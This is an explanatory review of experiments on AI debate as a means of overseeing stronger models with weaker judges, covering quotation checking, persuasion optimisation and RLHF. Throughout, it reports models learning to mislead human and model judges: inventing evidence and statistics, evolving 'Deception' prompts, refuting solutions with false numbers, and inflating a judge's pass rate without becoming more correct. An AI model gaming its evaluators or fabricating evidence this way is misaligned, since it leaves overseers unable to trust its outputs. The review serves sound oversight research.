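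In the experiment, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. If the models had improved equally at arguing for correct and incorrect answers, the gains of the two copies in a debate would have cancelled out, and accuracy would have stayed level. Khan and colleagues say the models improved more at arguing for the correct answer, but this describes the result more than it explains it.

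Their data on quotations suggest a reason. The scoring model had much the same instructions as the judge and saw each argument after the program had checked its quotations. Optimised debaters used more verified quotations on average, while weaker debaters were more likely to make quotations up. So choosing the most convincing argument partly meant choosing the one with the best real evidence, and the story usually contained better evidence for the correct answer. In the previous section's invented example with quotations, this would raise *p* (the true side's chance of finding a good quotation) more than *q* (the false side's chance).

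Rebuttal seems to have contributed less. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and in the first round neither debater had seen the other's argument. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell noticeably after the second round. These judges may have benefited from an opponent mainly because it supplied a second set of quotations.

### Human judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 paid workers and kept 21 as judges, choosing them by how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They avoided choosing by accuracy, because that would have required an answer key for the hard questions. The judges made 953 decisions about 47 questions. Some read a finished transcript, and others could question the debaters or the consultant between rounds. Debate beat consultancy in both versions, and debate judges who could ask questions did no better than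 those who could not.

The researchers read the transcripts of all 161 wrong decisions. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. These consultants quoted passages that seemed to support them and avoided the ones that didn't. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none could not tell whether it was missing from the story or the consultant was hiding it. In 67% of the debate errors, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often overlooking one that would have settled the matter. In 26%, it had not responded properly to its opponent. (Some errors had more than one cause.)

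Of the 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The human judges were also cautious. In debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those decisions were correct. Model judges were overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, and in a quarter of those cases it was more than 98% confident both times.

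The human study provides much better evidence that debate helps judges than that persuasiveness helps them. Before the main test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with different prompts and amounts of optimisation. The first used GPT-4 with no optimisation, and later ones used best-of-N or rewriting. Human accuracy in debates with a fixed transcript stayed between 86% and 92%, and accuracy in the main test, which used the most heavily optimised debaters, was also in that range. Best-of-N made no obvious difference to human accuracy, though each experiment used different questions, which could hide a small effect.

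Khan and colleagues also tested human judges with two debaters less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, which had a rating of 141. These were versions of Claude 2.1, rated 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, rated −60. Judges were less accurate with either of them than in any of the GPT-4 experiments. That fits the theory, but the two weaker models gave very similar results despite being 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and models are persuaded by different things. A developer who uses a model's verdicts to make debaters more persuasive therefore can't assume that people will also find them more persuasive.

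### Evolving prompts without verified quotations

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) also used QuALITY stories that the judge could not read, but its judge had no quotation tool, so it could not tell whether a debater's quotations from the story were real.

The researchers optimised the debaters' instructions, starting with 35 short prompts in seven families, such as Rationality ("You use logical deduction to win debates"), Emotional Appeal and Deception ("You invent data"). They ran a tournament between the prompts, dropped the worse half of each family, and had a language model write new ones in the style of those that remained. They repeated this for 20 generations. One version of the experiment selected prompts for winning debates, and the other selected pairs of prompts for leading the judge to the correct answer.

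Among prompts that survived by winning, those with higher Elo ratings also produced more accurate judges on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect. The worst case in the previous section would predict the opposite, since the judge had only unverified claims to go on. However, the figure comes from the smallest of the three models and only ten questions. It also covers all seven families, and in one, Inept Persuasion, Reedi and colleagues deliberately kept the losers. When both debaters argue incoherently, the judge can do little better than guess, so the correlation may show only that competent debaters inform the judge better than incompetent ones.

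The results at the top of the ratings are less reassuring. In a run with 100 questions, the Rationality prompts led for most of the experiment, but the Deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations. In a sample of evolved Deception prompts, most told the debater to present itself as the leading authority on the topic and to emphasise an overwhelming consensus, neither of which the judge could check. Reedi and colleagues say developers should not optimise for persuasion alone, because doing so can encourage deception.

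The main finding was about generalisation, or how well the prompts worked on questions not used to select them. With the smallest model and only three questions used for selection, judges were 11.7 percentage points less accurate on new questions than on those three if the prompts had evolved for truth, and 2.3 points more accurate if they had evolved for persuasion. With 100 questions, both differences were under half a point. The persuasion prompts generalised better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and number of questions. This makes sense because selection for persuasion does not use the correct answers and so cannot overfit to them. A prompt can also generalise perfectly by this measure if it works equally badly on old and new questions, but the persuasion prompts often matched or beat the truth prompts on new ones.

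### Choosing solutions by their approval

In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment studied best-of-N as a substitute for training that takes less compute. A model called the proposer wrote solutions to programming problems, visual puzzles and mathematical theorems to be proved in the language Lean. A critic attacked each solution, the proposer sometimes replied, and a weaker model, the judge, estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers generated 50 solutions per problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This let them calculate what would happen if either side chose its most successful arguments. They measured how often the chosen solution was correct, because training is meant to improve the answers, not the judge.

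This judge saw the whole problem and the whole solution, but it could not run the program or the proof checker. If a critic reported that a program failed on some input, the judge had to either check the claim by its own reasoning or trust the critic.

Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best raised the share of correct solutions on the visual puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, it raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions, which is judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed the decline. Letting the proposer reply improved results further on programming and puzzles but made them worse on the Lean proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

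Choosing the critic's most persuasive attacks made no measurable difference overall. A follow-up posted with the study suggests that many critiques help mainly because the judge's scores can be averaged, and that picking the strongest attack adds little. The study covered only 28 problems, mostly ones the proposer usually got wrong, and the researchers do not rule out a small benefit. Still, it gives no support for making critics as persuasive as possible.

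One of their examples shows that a persuasive critique can lead a judge to the right verdict without being true. A point moves at random around a branching network, and the program has to calculate the average number of moves it needs to visit every position. The proposed formula was wrong. One critique tried several small cases and found no error, so the judge still thought the solution was 59% likely to be correct. Another wrongly claimed that, for three positions in a row, starting from the middle, the answer should be 4 while the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

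Arcadia Alignment counts the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5, not the number the critique gives. The first move reaches one end, and reaching the other takes four more moves on average. The formula fails in this case, so the judge reached the right verdict, but because of a false claim. The critic was told to argue that every solution was wrong and never concede, so it could just as easily have used an invented number against a correct solution.

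### How general is the result?

When Khan and colleagues published *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, critics objected to the title. It sounds like a general law, but the result comes from one task in which the debaters could read a text and the judge could not. Policymakers who saw only the title might conclude that persuasive AI is good for the truth. Others replied that a title can't include every condition and that the paper discusses its limits. The abstract now specifies that the results are "on the QuALITY comprehension task". The title has not changed, though "led" would have been more accurate than "leads".

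The paper's appendix contains evidence for the objection. In earlier tests, GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard sets of questions, with no hidden text. On nine of the ten sets, it was less accurate than when it answered the questions directly. Debates between GPT-4 models did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either. Khan and colleagues suspected that the judge was too weak to weigh the arguments, and suggested trying again with better models.

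Later experiments without a hidden text have had mixed results. Carro and colleagues asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate but did not improve after a consultancy. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues found that on code and logic problems a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither study tested whether making the debaters more persuasive would help.

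Honesty training may also explain some of the advantage of arguing for the truth, because it can make models reluctant to lie. The models in Khan and colleagues' experiments often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, even when their instructions told them not to. Such concessions raise the judge's accuracy, so the researchers tried to reduce them, partly by evaluating prompts by Elo ratings instead of accuracy. But they acknowledge that their models still tended to be honest, and that debate may not work with deceptive models.

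*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they believed, although arguing against their beliefs could lead them to produce more elaborate, higher-quality arguments. This supports the claim that lying is harder, but the advantage depends on what the model believes. If that belief is wrong, the advantage would favour the wrong answer.

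Khan and colleagues also limit their conclusions to debates in which the debaters can show the judge verified evidence. They write that without it, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is true. When they removed the quotations and left only the arguments, the judges' accuracy fell.

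## How much depends on evidence the judge can trust?

In the experiments where persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, a program checked every quotation against the hidden story. Khan and colleagues also ran debates without quotations and debates with only quotations, to find out how much the quotations mattered.

### Quotations, arguments, or both

GPT-4-Turbo was both speaker and judge in this test, and speakers always used the best of 16 drafts of each statement. In the standard version, speakers could quote the story and argue in their own words. In a second version they could only quote, and in a third they could only argue in their own words.

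The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. Accuracy was low with arguments alone because a speaker defending the wrong answer can lie more easily when it doesn't have to show any evidence. More surprisingly, accuracy was much higher with quotations alone than with both, so the arguments must have helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because they make a debate easier for people to read.

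A debate of only quotations resembles the pixel game, where each side chose which genuine pixels to reveal and could add nothing else. Quotations also helped in consultancy, where no opponent could challenge them. That fits the earlier invented example, in which a judge relying only on checked quotations was right 75% of the time.

The arguments-only version removes both the quotations and the check on them, so its judge reads no words from the story. It therefore doesn't show whether unchecked quotations would help or hurt the judge. A test of the check itself would keep the quotations and change only the labels. Khan and colleagues came close to this when they relabelled genuine quotations, but they also adjusted the judge's instructions. They also found that model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to trust them.

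Checking was also unusually easy here because there was one fixed text to search. References to published work are much harder to check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automatic checker that agreed with human reviewers on only 46% of the sample they checked. The checker could not distinguish works that don't exist from works missing from the sources it searched, or determine whether a real work supported the claim.

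### What the ratings measured

Optimised debaters used more verified quotations, whichever model they were based on. GPT-4-Turbo, the most persuasive model, used mostly verified quotations, and Khan and colleagues think this is probably one reason it did so well. Claude models quoted more often but more briefly. Weaker debaters repeated their quotations more.

"Persuasiveness" in this experiment was therefore partly skill at finding real evidence. It is a weaker guide to how well a debater would do, or whether the debater's skill would favor the true answer, when the judge accepts unverified evidence. A scoring model that sees no quotations can judge an argument only by how plausible, detailed or confident it sounds.

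Khan and colleagues ran the arguments-only test at a single, high level of optimisation. They found that judges do worse without quotations at that level, but the test can't show whether optimising the debaters made judges less accurate. Suppose the judge was right 60% of the time in that test. With unoptimised debaters, it might have been right 70% of the time, which would mean greater persuasiveness did harm, or 55% of the time, which would mean greater persuasiveness helped even with nothing verified.

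To tell them apart, someone would have to run weak and strong debaters with and without the check, to see whether the benefit of stronger debaters shrinks or reverses without it. No study appears to have done this. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) varied how persuasive the debaters were, but its judge always saw the story through quotations. Reedi and colleagues ran debates between evolved prompts without a quotation check, but did no matching run with one.

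Relying on quotations also puts an honest debater at a disadvantage when little in the text directly supports the correct answer. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. On the other hand, in 14% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had gone along with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence.

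Khan and colleagues expect verified evidence to take other forms in other fields. Debaters might run a simulator to settle a mathematical point or cite experimental data in physics. But a strong model may have learned things in training that it cannot trace to a source, and a quotation tool would not help with those.

### Adding arguments to genuine excerpts

Two earlier experiments had separated evidence from argument, using people as both writers and judges. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the first, in which 14 experienced writers argued for one of two answers to questions from a draft of QuALITY. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. The pay encouraged writers to make wrong answers convincing. They earned a bonus of $0.10 when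 a judge accepted a correct answer they had defended, and $0.50 when the answer was wrong.

The judges were 194 online workers. They could see the whole story, about 5,000 words, but had only 90 seconds. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the story, the excerpts and the arguments. Clicking on an excerpt took them to its place in the story, so they could check the context as well as the wording.

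Parrish and colleagues chose wrong answers that had tempted earlier readers who were in a hurry, readers who had plenty of time, or both. The judges' accuracy was as follows:

| Wrong answer had tempted | Story only | Story and excerpts | Story, excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups of readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

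Excerpts helped in every row, and adding arguments did not help further in any of them. Workers who said in a questionnaire afterwards that they had read the excerpts were significantly more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Of the 91 who replied, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them too misleading. The number of excerpts also swayed workers, with each additional excerpt making them 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it came with, or 4.2 points if there were arguments as well.

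The writers in this experiment never saw each other's work, so nobody pointed out bad arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals, each with its own excerpts. They chose the 16 best judges from a pool of 32, gave them five minutes for each decision and let them decline to answer.

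With excerpts alone, the judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% by the end. With arguments and rebuttals as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When Parrish and colleagues changed the scoring so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, they were right 66.7% of the time without arguments and 64.7% with them, and wrong about 13% of the time either way. Adding arguments made no statistically significant difference under either scoring rule.

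One of their examples suggests why an argument may add so little to an excerpt. To answer a question about an alien ship's main concern, both writers quoted the same exchange, in which the ship's machine begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters will be displeased if he arrives damaged. One writer correctly concluded that the machine wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. The other said that the masters were probably bounty hunters, since bounty hunters want their captives unharmed, but there are no bounty hunters in the story. The second writer's quotation was genuine, and only the explanation of it was false.

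Argument failed in both of these studies, but evidence had a modest success in the first, although people usually cite both as failures of debate. The results agree in direction with those of Khan and colleagues, whose test found that arguments did far more damage. The difference may be due to the judges' access to the story. A person who can look up an excerpt in context can test what a debater says about it, while Khan and colleagues' judge had to accept or reject the explanation without being able to check it.

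### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues showed the judge none of the story and found better debaters. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations in yellow. Consultants could write twice as much, so that a round was equally long in both procedures. The researchers also tested GPT-4 as a debater and as a consultant, always with human judges.

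| Speakers | Judge accuracy | New quoted characters per round, out of 500 | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | 84% | 362 | 2.7 |
| Human consultant | 74% | 402 | 4.0 |
| AI debaters | 78% | 127 | 3.8 |
| AI consultant | 80% | 169 | 4.2 |

Judges decided when to stop, and each extra round cost them points. If a judge continued *t* times and finished by giving the correct answer a probability of *p*, the score was

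log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

A judge who stopped immediately and gave 50–50 odds would score −1. On average, judges beat that score only in human debates, where they averaged −0.89. In the other three conditions, their average scores were between −1.16 and −1.24.

Human consultants quoted more of the story than human debaters did, and their sessions were longer, yet judges learned less from them. The amount of quotation alone can't explain this difference. Michael and colleagues suggest that having an opponent makes a debater's unquoted claims more believable. If one debater says that the captain never returned to the ship, and an opponent who has read the whole story doesn't quote a passage where he comes back, the claim is probably true. This is Lipman and Seppi's "believe unless refuted" rule. A consultant has no opponent to test their claims, so they have to support every claim with a quotation.

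Counting quotations therefore understates how much a debate depends on verification. Without certified quotations, the opponent could make up the captain's return, and the judge could no longer treat silence as evidence.

Even with genuine quotations, the rule sometimes fails. In at least one debate, the dishonest side convinced the judge that the honest side had lied. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed. In 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. A mistake could have more than one cause. Judges usually turned sharply against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, even though Michael and colleagues had told them only to work out the right answer, not to punish lies.

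GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was material it had already quoted, compared with 3% for people. It was also a poor liar. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, whereas judges facing a lying AI consultant were right 87% of the time. Judges were right only 74% of the time when the AI consultant told the truth, because its lies were clumsy enough to notice and judges never fully stopped suspecting an honest consultant of hiding something.

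Michael and colleagues read the table as a sign that greater skill improves debate and worsens consultancy, because judges were more accurate with human speakers than with AI speakers in debate (84% against 78%) but less accurate in consultancy (74% against 80%). Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they optimised models. But the table is weak support for it, because the AI and human results did not differ significantly in either procedure. The human debaters also quoted nearly three times as much new material per round as the AI debaters, so skill and verified evidence rose together here as well.

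The gap between human debate and human consultancy was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The comparison is also flawed because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, with a somewhat different set of participants. They repeated their analysis with partial controls for these differences.

### With and without a hidden text

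Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two situations directly. They ran debates at Google DeepMind on 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and a tool verified quotations from it. The other six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models of varying strength acted as judges.

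Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Against the naive baseline, the hidden article made all the difference. When there was one, debate improved every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. When there wasn't, the results for text questions were mixed:

- Gemma 7B was more accurate without a debate.
- GPT-3.5 was more accurate with one (*p* = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
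- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, was less accurate with one.

Some of the gain from debate follows from the design, because a judge who can't see the article can do little more than guess, and any genuine quote from the debaters helps. Every judge did even better when it read the article itself. The gain in the hidden-text setting therefore measures both how well debaters deliver information and how well debate exposes lies. A judge who already has all the information can gain only from the exposure of lies.

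Kenton and colleagues also rated five debaters of different strengths, so their study comes closest to varying both persuasiveness and evidence. All five argued better for correct answers than for wrong ones. With a hidden article, the more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts and seemed to have a slightly larger advantage when arguing for the truth. Without a hidden article, the debaters differed less, both in their ratings and in the accuracy of the verdicts, and there was no clear trend. The researchers suspect that judges pay less attention to the debaters when they can examine the question themselves.

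Kenton and colleagues found that persuasiveness helps less outside the hidden-text setting, but this doesn't show that the benefit depends on verified evidence. In a mathematics problem, the judge has the whole problem and can test each step, if it is able to, rather than take the debater's word. The worst case for unverified claims is a hidden text with no check on quotations. Kenton and colleagues did not run that case, so we can't tell from their results what effect persuasiveness would have there.

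Best-of-N had less effect for Kenton and colleagues than for Khan and colleagues. Choosing the best of four arguments appeared to raise a debater's rating, but it didn't make the judge significantly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for training, since best-of-N is meant to imitate training. However, they asked the debater model to pick the most persuasive of its own four arguments, while Khan and colleagues used the judge model's probabilities, which may optimise more strongly.

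They also let speakers choose their own answers, which is closer to how developers would use such a system. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the text questions without one. Judges tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. When an opponent also argued, judges caught wrong choices much more often but accepted right ones somewhat less often.

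Human judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues became more accurate after reading debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, although neither side had a privileged text to quote. A debate can therefore inform a human judge without verified quotations. These judges started below chance because the experiment was designed so that about half of them would begin with a false belief about the general topic, and they finished not far above chance. When other judges answered a related question that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

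The rules may have made lies easier to spot. Carro and colleagues required each debater to stay consistent with a broader story about the topic. For the debater on the wrong side, that story was false, such as one in which supersonic aircraft had never existed. A judge who remembers Concorde has reason to doubt that debater, with or without quotations.

### When the judge has to do the checking

A judge that can see the problem can in principle verify a claim itself. Elasky and colleagues studied this setting with programming problems and visual puzzles. A proposer wrote a solution and argued for it, then a critic, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison procedure, the proposer argued without a critic.

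The judge's score was its macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. If 74% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves them all is 74% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only about 43%.

The critic helped in three of the five model pairings. For the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the last two columns of the table show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

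| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain from critic, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

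Elasky and colleagues conclude that, to help, a critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is after reading the solution alone. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was at most about a point better than the judge. The critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, including those two, so that advantage isn't enough.

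The judge must also verify the criticism. In the successful pairings, the critic named an input on which the program failed or a grid that contradicted the proposed rule, and the judge worked through that case. A weak judge may be unable to find such a case, but confirming one is much easier. As a result, the judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

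The judges in the other two pairings treated the criticism as testimony. They usually worked through the problem themselves when they heard only the proposer, but once there was a critic, they often just summarised what each side had said. When the critic made only an opening statement, the rate of checking fell to 16% for gpt-oss-20B and 25% for Qwen3-4B. An opponent can thus make a judge less careful, and a judge that only weighs one speaker's word against another's is in the position of someone listening to cheap talk, even though it can see the whole problem.

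More argument did not help in any pairing. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict on 94–99% of solutions whether or not it saw the debaters' later speeches. On two of the code pairings, Elasky and colleagues also replaced the critic, who might disagree with the consultant, with a second advocate to see whether the extra computation explained the gain. This didn't close the gap for the larger Qwen models.

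Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, so we can't tell from this experiment which matters more, or whether both just reflect more capable models. The gain also depended on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain fell from 14 points to 7.3.

The critics were not trying to mislead, either. They could agree with a good solution, and they mostly erred by approving bad ones rather than by inventing faults. A critic trained to win might learn to invent faults, like the critic in Arcadia Alignment's example that refuted a wrong formula with a wrong number. The successful judges scored within three points of the critic, which is a good result if the critic is honest. Elasky and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how those judges would perform with a dishonest critic.

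## What happens when models are trained to convince a judge?

Most of the debaters described so far had not been trained on a judge's verdicts. Best-of-N and tournaments between prompts only select among outputs a model can already produce, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. It makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely, so over many steps the model can pick up habits it would almost never have shown by chance. When the reward is a judge's verdict, those habits can include any tactic that persuades the judge, even a misleading one.

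### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how ordinary training on human approval affects the people who give it. They used questions about QuALITY stories, each with two possible answers, and a set of programming problems. For the stories, the reward came from models trained to predict human ratings, as is usual in RLHF. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed its two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

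Real evaluators then judged the models' work from before and after training. They had either the whole story but only three minutes to judge, or a program they could run and ten minutes.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
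| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were barely more often correct after training than before. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

The story model invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsense or irrelevant to the answer. After training, it produced convincing statistics. The contradictions partway through its arguments, which had made it easy to catch, also stopped. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones passed the three to five tests that evaluators wrote for them.

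When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong, so the fault lay in the reward. The models were small and the evaluators were rushed, but the evaluators could read the text, unlike the judge in a hidden-text debate.

### An answer key the judge never sees

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts instead of human ones. A version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then trained it on pairs of its answers, making it more likely to write the kind it had accepted and less likely to write the kind it had rejected, and ran the whole cycle twice.

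Zhou kept the correct answers out of both the judge's instructions and the training, and used them only to check the final number in each solution. On 1,319 new problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. A developer without the hidden check would have seen what looked like a nearly perfect model. In a control run, Zhou rewarded the model for matching the correct answers instead. The pass rate did not inflate, and accuracy rose by three points.

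Some arithmetic shows where the approval came from. If a share *a* of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a fraction *t* of the right ones and *f* of the wrong ones,

pass rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*.

In one of Zhou's runs, the judge approved about 96% of right answers (*t*) both before and after training, while the share of wrong answers it approved (*f*) rose from 65% to 91%. Correcting a wrong answer would have raised its chance of approval by 31 points before training but by only 6 points after. So the model gains less from being right as it gets better at making errors look right. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, the judge's accuracy would have dropped from 66% to 53%.

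The gap between the pass rate and the model's true accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou deliberately kept that share high by making the model answer without first reasoning at length. When the model could reason, it was right about 84% of the time and the gap was about 9 percentage points. The size of the gap in the main result therefore depends heavily on the set-up, although any model working near the limit of its ability will get enough answers wrong to allow similar inflation. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate was inflated in only three of five runs.

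A second opinion from another model may not solve this problem. Zhou asked other models, none of which had supplied any reward, to rescore the answers, and found that the trained model's errors were more convincing to them as well. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers from before training and 57% of those from after it. Qwen3-14B, a larger relative of the original judge, accepted 57% and 77%. A panel of three models from different families, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, passed 44% and 55%.

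The panel was stricter than any of its members, so the extra judges helped a little, but much less than if their mistakes had been unrelated. Three judges who each miss half of the errors, independently of one another, would all miss the same error only one time in eight. But if every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, the same answers will fool them all. Zhou proves that on this assumption no ordinary voting rule prevents the problem, because any rule that favours answers with more votes becomes more likely to accept wrong answers as they become more plausible. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of the model's wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

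The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it was kept from relying on the model's answer. When told to recompute the solution, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems alone, so it had been approving errors it was able to catch. In another test, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted only a match. When this verdict was used as the model's reward, the judge accepted none of the wrong answers in either cycle, although the model's accuracy stayed flat.

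This remedy requires a judge who can solve the problem and an answer short enough to compare, so it is of little use when the debaters know things the judge cannot work out. On programming problems, committing to an answer first made the weakest judge worse.

### Persuaders with private evidence

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested a judge who had no verified evidence, using criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One model played the prosecutor and had a list of the evidence that nobody else could see. Another played a juror, who gave a probability of conviction after each of three speeches. Nobody spoke for the defence. The prosecutor was instructed to be honest, and its reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's probability.

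After training, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models shifted a sceptical juror by an average of 86 points, up from 49 before training. The juror went from 10% sure of conviction to about 96%. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutor also more often distorted real evidence and told the juror what to believe. Models trained against a sceptical juror invented evidence in nearly every trial, compared with 73% of trials for models trained against a juror who started at 50%.

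Wei and colleagues detected the prosecutor's inventions with the same model that had played the juror. The juror had only the prosecutor's speeches to go on, but as an auditor the model could compare them with the evidence list. The prosecutor sought a conviction in every case, so the experiment does not measure judge accuracy. It shows what training rewards when a prosecutor can make any claim without penalty and nobody can contradict it.

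The prosecutor did not always recognise that its invented claims were false. When asked whether they were true, it made more mistakes the longer it had trained, and more in the courtroom role than outside it. But these mistakes can't fully explain its use of forbidden tactics. When the researchers also trained it to recognise inventions, it did so almost perfectly but used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

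Taking 0.3 off the reward for each forbidden tactic worked better, on a scale where moving the juror from 0% to 100% earns 1. This penalty reduced the number of tactics by more than half. With the penalty, the prosecutor's persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter. Pressure on the juror declined most, while distortion of the evidence was harder to remove. Similarly, Kartik's model of costly lying predicts that exaggeration persists under a moderate penalty. The penalty again depended on an auditor who could see the evidence.

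Competition does not fix this if the rivals can't answer each other. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on contests in which simulated customers, voters or social media users chose between two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. The models won more often after training, and real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to those it wrote before training 56% of the time. Falsehoods usually increased, but from low rates. Misrepresentation in that model's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. In social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other.

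### Debaters who can quote

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had earlier used reinforcement learning to train debaters based on Claude 2 in the hidden-text setting, with a check on quotations. Each debater wrote a single opening statement about a QuALITY story without seeing its opponent's. The winner's reward was the judge's margin of preference, and the loser's penalty was the same amount.

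The debaters learned to win more often, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% because Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on questions with known answers. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, even after training on the same questions.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a clearer gain a year later. The researchers first trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts and then kept it fixed. The training mattered because the original GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. The debaters were 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. At each turn, a debater wrote two speeches and the debate continued separately from each. The researchers then trained the debater to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's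 side.

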